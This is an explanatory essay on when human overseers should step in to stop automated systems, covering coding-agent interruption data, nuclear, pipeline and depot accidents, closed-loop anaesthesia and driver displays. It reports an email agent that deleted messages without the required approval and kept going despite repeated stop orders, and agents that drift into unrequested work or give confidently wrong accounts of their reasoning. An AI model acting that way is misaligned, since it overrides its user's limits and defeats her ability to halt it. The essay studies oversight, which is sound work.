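That is plausible, but the two trends could have other causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users who wanted automatic approval had to change a setting, which takes some familiarity with the product. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And the figures compare newer users with those who kept using the product, so they don't show that the same sessions had both more automatic approval and more interruptions.

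The rate of interruptions per turn is also hard to interpret as a measure of vigilance. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute would often have returned to a finished turn. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn. A long turn gives the user more chances to interrupt but is harder to watch. If experienced users had longer turns, their interruptions per turn could rise even if they watched no more closely.

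Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The fall is consistent with people intervening less partly because the agent went wrong less often, but they may also have been paying less attention.

Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed what they wanted.

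None of these categories is limited to interruptions that prevented harm. "Corrections" could include both stopping a deletion just in time and asking for a variable to be renamed. The category also combines users who preempted a mistake with users who stepped in after seeing one. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare the time of each interruption with the time of the first sign of trouble in the log.

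Most of what agents do can be corrected afterward. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But some turns contain hundreds of calls. At that rate, a turn with 125 calls would include one irreversible action on average, and a user who waited to review the finished work would see it too late to prevent it.

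### Objecting after the agent has finished

Logs from outside the company show that users correct coding agents mostly after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their agent logs alongside their code. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after 45.7%, about ten times as many, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

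Those ten are not all cases of waiting too long. If the agent has written a faulty function and nobody has used it yet, the programmer can ask for a new one and lose only a few minutes. Half the turns in these logs lasted less than about 20 seconds, so letting the agent finish was often as quick as stopping it. If the work was easy to redo, a programmer following the rule of waiting until the last effective moment would also object often and interrupt rarely.

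When programmers interrupted, they often did so before the agent had changed anything. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one Claude Code uses to leave planning mode and start work, although this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often step in just before the agent acts on a plan. Some of these users may have been rejecting a plan the agent had presented for approval, which is answering a prompt rather than interrupting live work.

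Other interruptions came after the agent had visibly gone wrong. One programmer asked an agent to update a project's introductory text file, and it started running installation commands instead. The programmer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

The logs probably understate serious failures, because a programmer who gives up on the agent's work altogether may never save the session with the code, which keeps it out of the collection. The contributors are also early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The pushback figure is less reliable because an AI model assigned the labels. In a test on 100 messages, the model and people agreed 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

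### How often agents ask

An agent that asks when it is unsure spares the overseer some of the work of deciding when to step in. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They call the difference surprising and do not explain it.

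The most likely explanation is that the two studies counted different things. Claude Code has a tool for asking questions, which pauses the work and shows the user options. Baumann and colleagues use a call to this tool as their example of asking, and seem to have counted such calls. Anthropic instead had Claude read completed turns and judge why the agent had stopped. The reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and requesting missing passwords or access (12%). An agent that ended its turn by writing "Which of these would you prefer?" could count as asking in Anthropic's analysis without using the tool.

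The users also differed. Anthropic's data covered everyone who used the product interactively, including beginners, whose requests may be vaguer. The programmers who published their logs may have given clearer instructions or told the agent not to ask. A change in the product over time seems a weaker explanation, because Baumann and colleagues found that the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Applying both methods to the same sessions would show how much of the gap comes from how they count.

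The answer affects how much an overseer should infer from an agent's silence. Silence is a reason to leave an agent alone if it asks whenever it is unsure, but poor evidence that the work is going well if it asks in 3% of turns and users object to nearly half. Neither analysis shows whether the agent asked at the right moments. An agent that asks the user to choose a colour and then deletes a folder without asking would raise the rate of asking but still fail to ask when it should.

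### Why developers seldom watched

Logs can show that nobody interrupted, but not whether anyone was watching. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched in real time, and most never actively read the agent's account of its reasoning. When they did look, they usually only glanced. One reason for caution about the account was that it could be wrong, which one developer estimated happened about 10% of the time, adding that the agent sounded confident anyway.

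Instead of watching, some developers relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long task or a conversation with many turns. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent began to do things nobody had asked for. Anthropic attributed 17% of interruptions to a slow, stalled or excessive agent, which suggests that other users respond to similar cues.

When an agent has been running for a long time, it is sensible to check whether it is stuck in a loop or has lost track of the task. But monitoring for long run times doesn't help an overseer catch a fast mistake. The programmer with the full disk would lose the month of measurements in less than a second, and the task would finish sooner than expected.

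Two developers also found that pausing the agent to explain a mistake was inefficient or did not get it back on course. One of them had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting like this loses all the work done so far, which is a reason to step in early or to save the work at intervals. Some developers tried to avoid having to choose between stopping the agent and letting it continue by taking precautions before it started. One kept a list of things that the agent must never delete.

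The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company. In the interviews, developers explain why a person might not be watching, which no log can show. But people remember only roughly when they stepped in, and they can't describe mistakes they never noticed.

### Stopping an agent that was deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used her phone to try to stop an agent called OpenClaw, but could not. The agent ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes a screenshot of the exchange. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, also reported the incident.

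Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did. The agent then began deleting emails.

In the screenshot, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a list to keep. Yue ran to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she shut down all its processes on the machine.

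Yue noticed the problem while there were still emails to save, and she gave a clear order within about a minute. She was too late because reaching a control that worked took too long. An overseer who relies on a stop message that the agent ignores has to allow time to run to the computer, and may discover this only during the emergency.

Yue believed that the agent would wait for her approval, so she had no reason to watch it. Once the instruction to wait was gone, she was supervising the agent live without knowing it. The successful trial on the test inbox may have made this harder to foresee, because the small inbox never filled the agent's memory and so never exposed the fault.

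A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, and people are more likely to post about an agent that ignored them than about one that stopped when told. But the incident does include timestamped messages from the overseer, which the crash files and the published log statistics lack.

### What would have happened without the intervention

Crash files can show when a hazard became visible and when the driver braked. Agent logs can show which action came just before an interruption. Interviews can reveal whether the person was suspicious, impatient or looking at something else. But even if all three were available for the same event, nobody would know what the system would have done if the person had not intervened.

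This gap makes it impossible to calculate the value of the interventions from the records. Baumann and colleagues found a rate of 45 interruptions per 1,000 turns of a coding agent. Suppose a needless interruption causes a loss of 1 and a failure causes a loss of 100. The log would be the same whether the agent would have done harm in five of the 45 cases or in none. With five, the interruptions prevented a loss of 500 and caused a loss of 40. With none, they prevented nothing and caused a loss of 45.

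Simulation can provide some evidence of what would have happened if the overseer had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company used it after test drivers took over from its self-driving cars. Engineers started from the recorded positions and movements of the car and everyone around it, then simulated the next few seconds without the takeover. If the simulated car hit something, they counted a potential collision and could use the case to improve the software. If it stopped in time, the takeover probably wasn't needed to avoid a collision.

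The method works best over a few seconds, because the simulation relies on guesses about how other people would have reacted. It also requires the software that was driving, which outside researchers seldom have. Wang and Zhou could not have used it on the factory systems in their recordings.

A similar test for coding agents could use a copy of the files as they were when a programmer interrupted the agent. A researcher could let the agent continue from there many times, since it may act differently on each run, and count how often it does harm. If it deleted the measurements in 3 of 100 runs, the risk at the interruption would have been about 3%, well above the earlier example's threshold of 1 in 5,000. The copy would need safe stand-ins for any bank, mail server or live database the agent could reach.

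## Rules and experience in process plants and anaesthesia

Nuclear operators, pipeline controllers and anaesthetists faced the overseer's timing problem long before programmers did. In industrial plants, designers solve part of it before any emergency. They work out how quickly each hazard would develop, and automate the response if a person could not act in time.

### Thirty minutes without the operator

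*Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985) is a rule from KTA, the committee that writes Germany's nuclear safety standards. It covers reactor protection systems, which detect an accident in a nuclear plant and start the response. Under this rule, designers must build the plant so that controlling an accident requires no manual protective action in the first 30 minutes. They may make justified exceptions for very rare events, such as an impact from outside during refuelling.

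The rule sets out what the plant must be able to do, and it doesn't forbid operators to act sooner. But under the same clause, designers should let operators start, interrupt or reset protective actions by hand only in justified exceptional cases. During the first half-hour, operators should therefore have little need to intervene and few ways to do so. They can spend the time finding out what has happened.

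KTA also distinguishes protective actions by what they could do if triggered by mistake. An emergency shutdown of the reactor cannot prevent any other protective action, so a needless one mainly loses the plant some output. Other actions can interfere with each other. For example, closing a valve to isolate a leak might also block the flow of cooling water. Designers have to avoid such actions where they can and justify the ones they keep. In the earlier notation, c is small for a needless shutdown but may be large for a needless valve closure.

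When certain alarms sound, the rules require operators to start a protective action within a set time, whatever they think the cause is.

The 1985 text remained in force unchanged after reviews in 1990, 1995 and 2000. KTA published the current edition in November 2015. Germany's last power reactors closed in 2023.

An earlier edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 set minimum times that a plant design had to allow before its safety analysis could count on an operator to act. If an accident would leave less time, the action had to be automatic. According to the catalogue GlobalSpec, these times were not meant as a basis for procedures or training. An operator who already knew what to do had no reason to wait for the minimum time to pass.

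The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how to identify, calculate and validate the time limits for manual actions. Validation matters because a calculated time may be optimistic. Suppose an accident leaves operators 12 minutes to open a valve, and test crews take between 8 and 14 minutes. The average crew would finish in time, but the plant could not rely on every crew to do so. Similarly, a takeover request timed for the average driver comes too late for some drivers.

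### The deadline for answering an alarm

Chemical engineers call the time between a failure and the resulting harm the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote a definition from the standard for industrial safety systems: it runs from the failure to the hazardous event, assuming that the automatic protection does nothing. For an alarm, they estimate the time available as

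(value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

This period starts later than the one in the definition, because the process first has to drift from its normal value to the alarm point. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) makes a similar distinction for automatic protection, which has only the time left after the process reaches its trip point to act.

Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a design for a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. They first used the formula, then simulated each fault, because temperatures and pressures rarely change at a steady rate. They compared the results with the 20 to 30 minutes that the industry guideline EEMUA 191 recommends as the minimum time for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. The last column of this table shows how slowly each hazard would have to develop to leave the operator 20 minutes.

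| Hazard | Normal value | Alarm | Limit | Fastest steady change that leaves 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot gas leaving a compressor | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C | 2°C a minute |
| High pressure in a column | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar | 0.22 bar a minute |
| Low liquid level in the column | 33% | 20% | 5% | 0.75 percentage points a minute |

All three hazards developed much faster than this. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm answered by an operator could not count as an effective safety layer for any of them.

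Setting an alarm closer to the normal value gains time, though sometimes only a little, and makes false alarms more likely. If the compressor gas heated up by 4°C a minute, the alarm at 80°C would leave 10 minutes, and even an alarm at the normal temperature of 62°C would leave only 14.5 minutes. In the column, the pressure alarm is already just 0.3 bar above normal.

The operator cannot use the whole interval either. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines response time as ending when action is required to prevent the consequences, which is before they occur. This deadline is the same as the last effective moment. If closing a valve takes three minutes to bring the temperature under control, an operator with 10 minutes until the limit has seven to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act.

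An operator who has enough time may still not use it well. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) argues that designers can estimate human performance but can't calculate it, and asks whether they could confidently assume that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms. A designer can measure how fast a tank fills, but has much less evidence about how a tired operator will respond to an alarm that has often been false.

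### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, shows how an intervention can turn a small failure into a large one. At about four in the morning, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Five seconds later the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

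Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. This was the right response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later, an operator switched off one pump and throttled the other, cutting the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators later began draining water from the system.

They did this because one gauge led them to think that the system was too full. The gauge measured the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that is connected to the reactor and uses a cushion of steam to keep the pressure steady. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because losing the cushion would make pressure harder to control. But the system as a whole was running short of water. The level in the tank was rising because water was escaping through the valve at the top and, soon afterwards,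 because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank.

| What the instruments showed | How the operators understood it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve had closed | The light showed only the signal to the valve, which was stuck open |
| The pressurizer level was rising | The system had plenty of water | Steam was displacing water from the reactor |
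| Pressure was low while the level was high | They had never seen this combination | Water was escaping |
| The pipe below the relief valve was as hot as 285°F | Heat remained from the valve's earlier opening | Steam and water were still flowing through it |
| Water was collecting under the reactor | They did not know where it came from | It had come through the relief valve |

The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. By then, much of the reactor core was uncovered and badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have stayed undamaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not throttled the emergency pumps.

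The operators therefore made both of the overseer's mistakes. They interfered with emergency cooling that was working, and for more than two hours they failed to act on a valve that the automatic system was not going to close. Advice to trust the automation would have helped with the pumps but not with the valve. More useful advice would have been to keep the pumps running until a second instrument confirmed that there was too much water, since the low pressure suggested otherwise.

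In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission accepted that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the cooling on, but it did not think "operator error" explained much. Training had prepared the operators poorly for serious accidents, and the procedures were confusing enough to lead them to the wrong action. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones.

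The plant's supplier also had a warning from an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators too interfered with the emergency pumps because the level was rising. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident did no serious damage. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the supplier urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. Because the mistake had been harmless, it was easy to treat the outcome as evidence that the operators' judgment was good enough.

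The Commission also criticised how the industry had divided work between people and machines. Engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which develops so fast that the response has to be automatic. Smaller failures develop slowly, so operators might have to control them, but engineers had studied them less. A designer who assigns tasks purely by speed may therefore leave operators with the failures that are hardest to understand. Bainbridge made a similar complaint about automation four years later.

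A 30-minute period with no manual interference would probably have saved the core, because the emergency pumps would have kept running. The Commission found that this would have been enough even if the relief valve had stayed open as long as it did.

### A pipeline restarted twice

Operators can also wait far too long, as they did after an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the rupture at 5:58 p.m., during the last stages of a planned shutdown. Enbridge, the pipeline's owner, did not respond to the rupture for more than 17 hours. In that time, the control room restarted the line twice, which pumped out 81% of the spilled oil.

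The control room had received repeated leak alarms over three shifts. Staff attributed them to column separation, in which low pressure in part of a pipeline turns some of the oil to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. When the pumps restart, more oil goes in than comes out until the gap fills. A burst pipe causes the same imbalance, but pumping never corrects it. In the first few minutes, the two can look alike to a controller, as the late and blind versions of the braking system did to the motorway driver.

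Enbridge already had a rule for this situation. In 1991, another of its lines had burst in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and controllers had also blamed column separation and a faulty instrument. They kept pumping for more than an hour and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Afterwards, the company barred controllers from running a line for more than 10 minutes with unexplained readings. In 2010 its staff exceeded that limit. According to the Canadian news site The Tyee (2012), a manager who knew why the rule existed approved a third restart. Enbridge finally acted when another utility reported the leak.

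The German 30-minute rule sets the minimum time for which the plant must cope without help, whereas Enbridge's 10-minute rule set the maximum time for which controllers could keep looking for a harmless explanation. A maximum time limit suits a process that is safe to stop. Leaving the pipeline shut would have delayed some deliveries, while pumping into a burst pipe polluted a wetland, so even a small chance of a rupture justified keeping the pipeline shut.

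The rule failed because people could set it aside while they were convinced of the harmless explanation, which was when they needed the rule. The limit would have been harder to waive if someone outside the control room had been required to confirm that the pipe was intact before any restart.

### A gauge that stopped moving

Unlike at Enbridge, where staff misread the alarms, no alarm sounded at the Buncefield oil depot north of London as a tank filled with petrol overnight in December 2005. Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, reports that the tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The gauge's three alarms could not sound because the stuck reading was below their settings. A separate switch should have closed the valves when the tank was too full, but it did not work because the installers had left off a padlock it needed.

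Petrol began to spill from the roof at about 5:37 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. The vapour spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6:01. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

The supervisor had plenty of time to act, but the control room's practice was to fill a tank until an alarm sounded. In effect, the staff were relying on a takeover request from a system that had failed silently. The only visible sign of trouble was that the displayed level did not change while petrol was flowing in. An overseer who had worked out when the tank should be full could have noticed this within minutes. However, the regulators found that staff had little control over two of the three pipelines supplying the site and lacked the information to manage the incoming fuel precisely, so even predicting when the tank would be full was hard.

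The gauge had also stuck intermittently since a service in August. Each time, the people on site dealt with the symptom and carried on.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

Accident reports describe a few decisions in detail but can't show how operators usually choose between automatic and manual control. John Lee and Neville Moray studied that choice in the early 1990s with a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants had to heat as much juice as possible to the right temperature without spoiling it. They could run each of the two pumps and the heater by hand or automatically, and switch at any time. The plant sometimes developed faults. Participants regularly rated how much they trusted the automatic controls and how confident they were of doing the job themselves.

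In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), Lee and Moray reported that people generally used the automatic controls when their trust in them exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when the reverse was true. A statistical model based on these two ratings and each person's general preference for automatic or manual control explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controls.

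This resembles the earlier rule for an overseer who makes mistakes, except that the participants were comparing their feelings about themselves and the controller, and either feeling can be wrong. An operator who overrates their own skill will take over from a controller that is performing better than they would. The operators at Three Mile Island were confident that they knew what a rising water level meant, but they were wrong.

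The comparison also leaves out how much harm each mistake does and how much time is available. In the juice plant, a participant who switched to manual too early could switch back. Time mattered more in *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks* (2000), by Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh. Participants ran a simulated central heating plant and had to deal with faults such as leaks before the faults did damage. A computer helped them, but its diagnoses were sometimes wrong. Participants' trust in the computer depended strongly on its reliability, but their self-confidence did not.

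An unreliable aid lowers people's trust in it without changing their self-confidence, which makes them more willing to take over. Taking over is sensible only if they can diagnose the fault themselves in the time available. A person who rightly distrusts a computer that is correct 70% of the time may still be correct less often than the computer when rushed. Participants in both experiments also faced far more faults than operators in a real control room would see in years, so they could learn how reliable the automation was. Real operators have to form their trust from long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

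### How closed-loop anaesthesia works

In most operations under general anaesthesia, the anaesthetist adjusts the drugs by hand. A closed-loop system makes some of those adjustments itself. Sensors on the patient's forehead record the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts the recording into a number, such as the bispectral index, which runs from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake). Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. A controller repeatedly compares the latest number with the target and speeds up or slows down a pump that delivers propofol, a common anaesthetic, into a vein. The anaesthetist chooses the target, watches the patient, and can take over the pump at any time.

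Propofol acts on the brain, but the pump puts it into the blood, and the drug takes time to pass from one to the other. Pharmacologists describe the delay with the equation

dE/dt = k(B − E)

where B is the concentration in the blood, E is the concentration at the site in the brain where the drug acts, and k sets how quickly E catches up with B. In a widely used model by Thomas Schnider and colleagues, k is about 0.46 per minute. If the blood concentration stays constant, the gap between the two halves every minute and a half.

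Because of the delay, the drug's effect keeps growing for a while after the pump stops. Suppose a faulty controller keeps the blood concentration at 6 units, starting with none in the brain, and that the patient is in danger once the brain concentration passes 3.5. (Apart from k, these numbers are invented.) With the pump running, the brain reaches 3.5 after 114 seconds. Suppose also that the blood concentration halves every two minutes once the anaesthetist stops the pump. The brain concentration goes on rising as long as the blood concentration is higher.

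To keep the brain concentration from passing 3.5, the anaesthetist has to stop the pump after 69 seconds, 45 seconds before the limit, when the concentration is only about 2.5. If the monitor also takes 30 seconds to process the signal, its display at that moment reflects a concentration of about 1.6, less than half the dangerous level. An anaesthetist who waited for the display to look alarming would stop the pump much too late to prevent the overdose.

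Because of the same delay, for the first minute or so after the controller cuts the dose, the patient's brain activity may look much as it would if the controller had done nothing. The pump's speed changes at once, so it is better evidence than the patient's condition for deciding whether to step in.

Stepping in too early is also dangerous, because a patient who gets too little propofol may wake during surgery. But the anaesthetist has an advantage over the motorway driver, because they may still be able to prevent injury after it is too late to prevent an overdose. If the overdose stops the patient's breathing, a ventilator can breathe for them until the drug wears off.

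### Trials and overrides

Closed-loop systems can keep to a target better than people do. In *Titration of Propofol for Anesthetic Induction and Maintenance Guided by the Bispectral Index* (2006), Liu, Chazot and colleagues randomly assigned 164 surgical patients to closed-loop or manual control of propofol. During surgery, the bispectral index was between 40 and 60 for 89% of the time under closed-loop control, compared with 70% under manual control.

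This is good evidence about routine control, but weaker evidence about whether an anaesthetist should override the controller in an emergency. The controller responds to one number, which can be wrong, for instance when electrical equipment or muscle activity disturbs the signal. An anaesthetist can also see that the surgeon is about to make a painful cut, or that the patient is bleeding, before the brain recording changes. A controller that performs better on average may therefore still need overriding when the anaesthetist has information it lacks.

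Direct evidence on when clinicians override these systems is scarce. Trials mostly measure how long the patient stayed in the target range. A simple count of overrides would have the same weakness as the records from cars. Researchers could feed the recorded readings back into the controller and compare its next doses with what the anaesthetist did. They would then need a model of the patient to estimate which was better.

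Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys device divided the work more cautiously. It delivered propofol for light to moderate sedation during examinations of the bowel and stomach. It monitored the patient's oxygen and breathing, and regularly prompted the patient, through an earpiece and a vibrating handset, to squeeze the handset. If it detected signs of too much sedation, it could preempt the clinician by reducing or stopping the drug, which was usually safe. A clinician had to order any increase, which could stop the patient's breathing.

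In a trial of 1,000 patients that Pambianco and colleagues published in 2011, those sedated with the device had smaller and shorter drops in blood oxygen than those who received ordinary care. But ordinary care used different drugs, so the trial could not separate the effect of the automatic control from that of propofol. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the device in 2010 and approved it in 2013, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the device in 2016 after poor sales, so there is little experience of its everyday use.

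The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, deals with the overseer more directly. It advises manufacturers to plan for when a device enters or leaves automatic control, and to provide a fallback mode for failures such as a lost sensor. It also recommends that they consider whether clinicians will rely on the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition, or lose the skill to take over, which are concerns Bainbridge also raised. The guidance is not binding, and it leaves manufacturers to work out how long a clinician has to respond with a particular drug and patient.

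### Planning ahead and answering alarms

Anaesthetists cope with short deadlines partly by making decisions in advance. *Planning Behavior and Its Functional Role in Interactions with Complex Systems* (Xiao, Milgram and Doyle, 1997), a study of anaesthetists at work, found that much of their planning consisted of anticipating what might go wrong with a particular patient and preparing for it. An anaesthetist who expects a difficult airway, for example, can lay out a second set of equipment beforehand. If the problem occurs, the anaesthetist has already found the equipment and chosen what to do, which leaves more time to save the patient.

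Preparation shortens the human response time in the formula for the last effective moment, so the overseer can safely wait longer. It also makes waiting more informative, because an overseer who has decided in advance which reading they would act on knows what to look for.

Alarms help less than their number suggests. Schmid and colleagues recorded 25 heart operations for *The Wolf Is Crying in the Operating Room* (2011). Over 124 hours, the equipment produced 8,975 alarms, or one every 50 seconds. About 80% led to no change in treatment. The other 20% still came about once every four minutes, which is too often to ignore.

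An alarm that leads to no treatment isn't necessarily false. In *Anesthesia Alarms in Context* (2001), Seagull and Sanderson observed how anaesthetists responded to alarms during surgery and found that an alarm's meaning depended on what the team was doing. An anaesthetist who briefly disconnects a breathing tube expects the alarm that follows, which confirms that the monitor is working. The same alarm during a quiet operation could mean that the tube has come loose. Many unanswered alarms are therefore not lapses in attention.

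The night staff at Buncefield lacked this kind of context. An anaesthetist has one patient, stands a metre or two away, and has usually caused the latest change, whereas a control-room operator may be watching hundreds of readings from equipment that nobody in the room has touched for hours.

### Applying these rules to cars and software

The method behind process safety time applies almost unchanged in other fields. The comparison is in seconds for the motorway driver. It also shows that the programmer with the full disk cannot rely on an alarm once the deletion has begun.

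The German waiting period depends much more on its setting. Thirty minutes is possible because a reactor can have enough cooling equipment to stay safe for that long without operator action, and because engineers have analysed a list of accidents and built an automatic response to each. There is no comparable list for a coding agent, and the agent is often the source of the hazard. Leaving it alone for a fixed period would only give it time to do more damage. The nearest equivalent would be a separate safeguard, such as an automatic backup that keeps every deleted file for 30 days. The programmer could then wait and investigate, much as the reactor operators can.

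A limit like Enbridge's is easier to apply to AI agents. A programmer could decide to stop an agent if it does something unexplained and the reason isn't clear within a minute. The same rule would be bad for a driver in the fast lane or an anaesthetist in the middle of an operation, because neither can safely pause.

Professional training can lead an overseer to intervene wrongly. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, and they throttled the pumps partly because their training had taught them a rule that was right in ordinary operation but wrong during a leak. Training helps an overseer most with failures that the trainers foresaw. For other failures, the overseer needs to know what the readings should be when the system is working, and to check more than one of them before overruling the system.

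## Interfaces that show what the system will do

An interface can show an overseer what the system has detected, what it plans to do, when it will act, and how sure it is. Designers often combine these on one screen, but each leaves out something different. The table gives invented examples for the motorway driver approaching a stopped car and for the programmer whose agent is clearing a full disk.

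| What the interface shows | On the motorway | On the full disk | What the overseer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system has detected | An outline of the stopped car | "This folder contains measurements" | Whether the system will act on it |
| What it plans to do | "Braking for stopped car" | "Delete the old results" | Whether the plan is right and will start in time |
| When it will act | "Braking starts at 90 metres" | "Deletion runs in 30 seconds" | Whether the system will do it |
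| How sure it is | "Low confidence" | "I may be wrong about which results are old" | What it will do, and whether its confidence is justified |

Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) noted in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface* that Level 2 features mainly use the instrument cluster to show their operating status. A driver who can see that the steering assistance is on still doesn't know whether the car has detected the lorry ahead.

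### What helps before the last effective moment

On a dry motorway, the driver has to start acting by 71 metres from the stopped car. The late version of the system brakes at 90 metres and looks the same as the blind version until then. If the dashboard announces at 180 metres that braking will start at 90, the driver knows that the system is set to brake and where to check that it does. With a foot already over the pedal, the driver can make much better use of the 0.6 seconds between the 90-metre and 71-metre points.

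A displayed plan is less useful if it doesn't show when the system will act. A car that displays "Braking for stopped car" might still start braking too late, and the driver couldn't tell whether the plan was on schedule or had failed.

A confidence display helps mainly by getting the driver ready to brake. Reaching the pedal takes half a second, or 15 metres, so a driver who already has a foot on the brake can wait until about 56 metres. The display would have to be very precise to settle whether to brake. If a crash is 100 times as bad as needless braking, the driver should brake unless the chance of failure is below about 1%. The driver should therefore brake at both 80% and 95% confidence. A scale with seven equal steps from 0 to 100% would put every case in which the driver should wait into the top step, along with many in which they should brake.

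### Showing the limits of cruise control

An overseer who knows a system's limits can sometimes tell that it will fail without knowing what it will try to do. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee simulated a system that could brake at no more than 0.28 g (about 2.7 metres per second squared). At 30 metres a second, it would need 164 metres to stop. If it hadn't started braking by that point, it could no longer stop in time, whatever it had detected. The motorway driver would then have another 3.1 seconds to step in before the 71-metre point, assuming the car had no separate emergency brake.

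Seppelt and Lee showed the limit of the cruise control's braking on a small dashboard screen. A yellow shape moved down the screen as the distance to the car ahead shrank, grew taller as a collision came closer, and widened as the closing speed rose. The shape was a triangle like a yield sign while the driver was catching up, and became a trapezoid when the car ahead pulled away. Fixed dashed lines marked the point beyond which the car needed more braking than the cruise control could provide.

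Twenty-four people drove the simulator, some with the display and some without. In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and had no collisions, while those without it had five.

The display doesn't seem to have led drivers to give up on the system while it was working. Between failures, both groups kept the cruise control on about two thirds of the time, with no significant difference. This suggests that drivers with the display didn't brake faster simply because it made them jumpy. The display may also have left them more attention to spare. Participants answered spoken questions about restaurants as they drove. In the drives with rain, those with the display took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 for the others, and were about as accurate.

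The display did not help when the radar lost the car ahead in heavy rain, which froze the shape for up to five seconds. This result is weak because drivers used the cruise control so little in the rain that there were few failures to compare. Seppelt and Lee also blame their design, because the shape faded as the rain grew heavier and the fading hid the freezing. But a better colour would not have shown drivers where the other car was, because the display depended on the same radar as the cruise control.

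Each drive with the cruise control could contain 44 failures in 20 minutes, far more than in real traffic. Seppelt and Lee suggest that the display might help more when failures are rare, because drivers then pay less attention to the automation. But drivers might also pay less attention to the display, and an experiment with so many failures can't show which effect is larger.

### Showing how sure the system is

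*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which the dashboard showed an uncertain-looking face when the situation was unclear, for instance when the car ahead was straddling two lanes. Drivers received no takeover request, so they had to decide for themselves whether to step in. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol stepped in with more time left before a collision. They also trusted the system more. Although higher trust can be dangerous, these drivers intervened more safely, perhaps because the symbol helped them judge when not to rely on the car.

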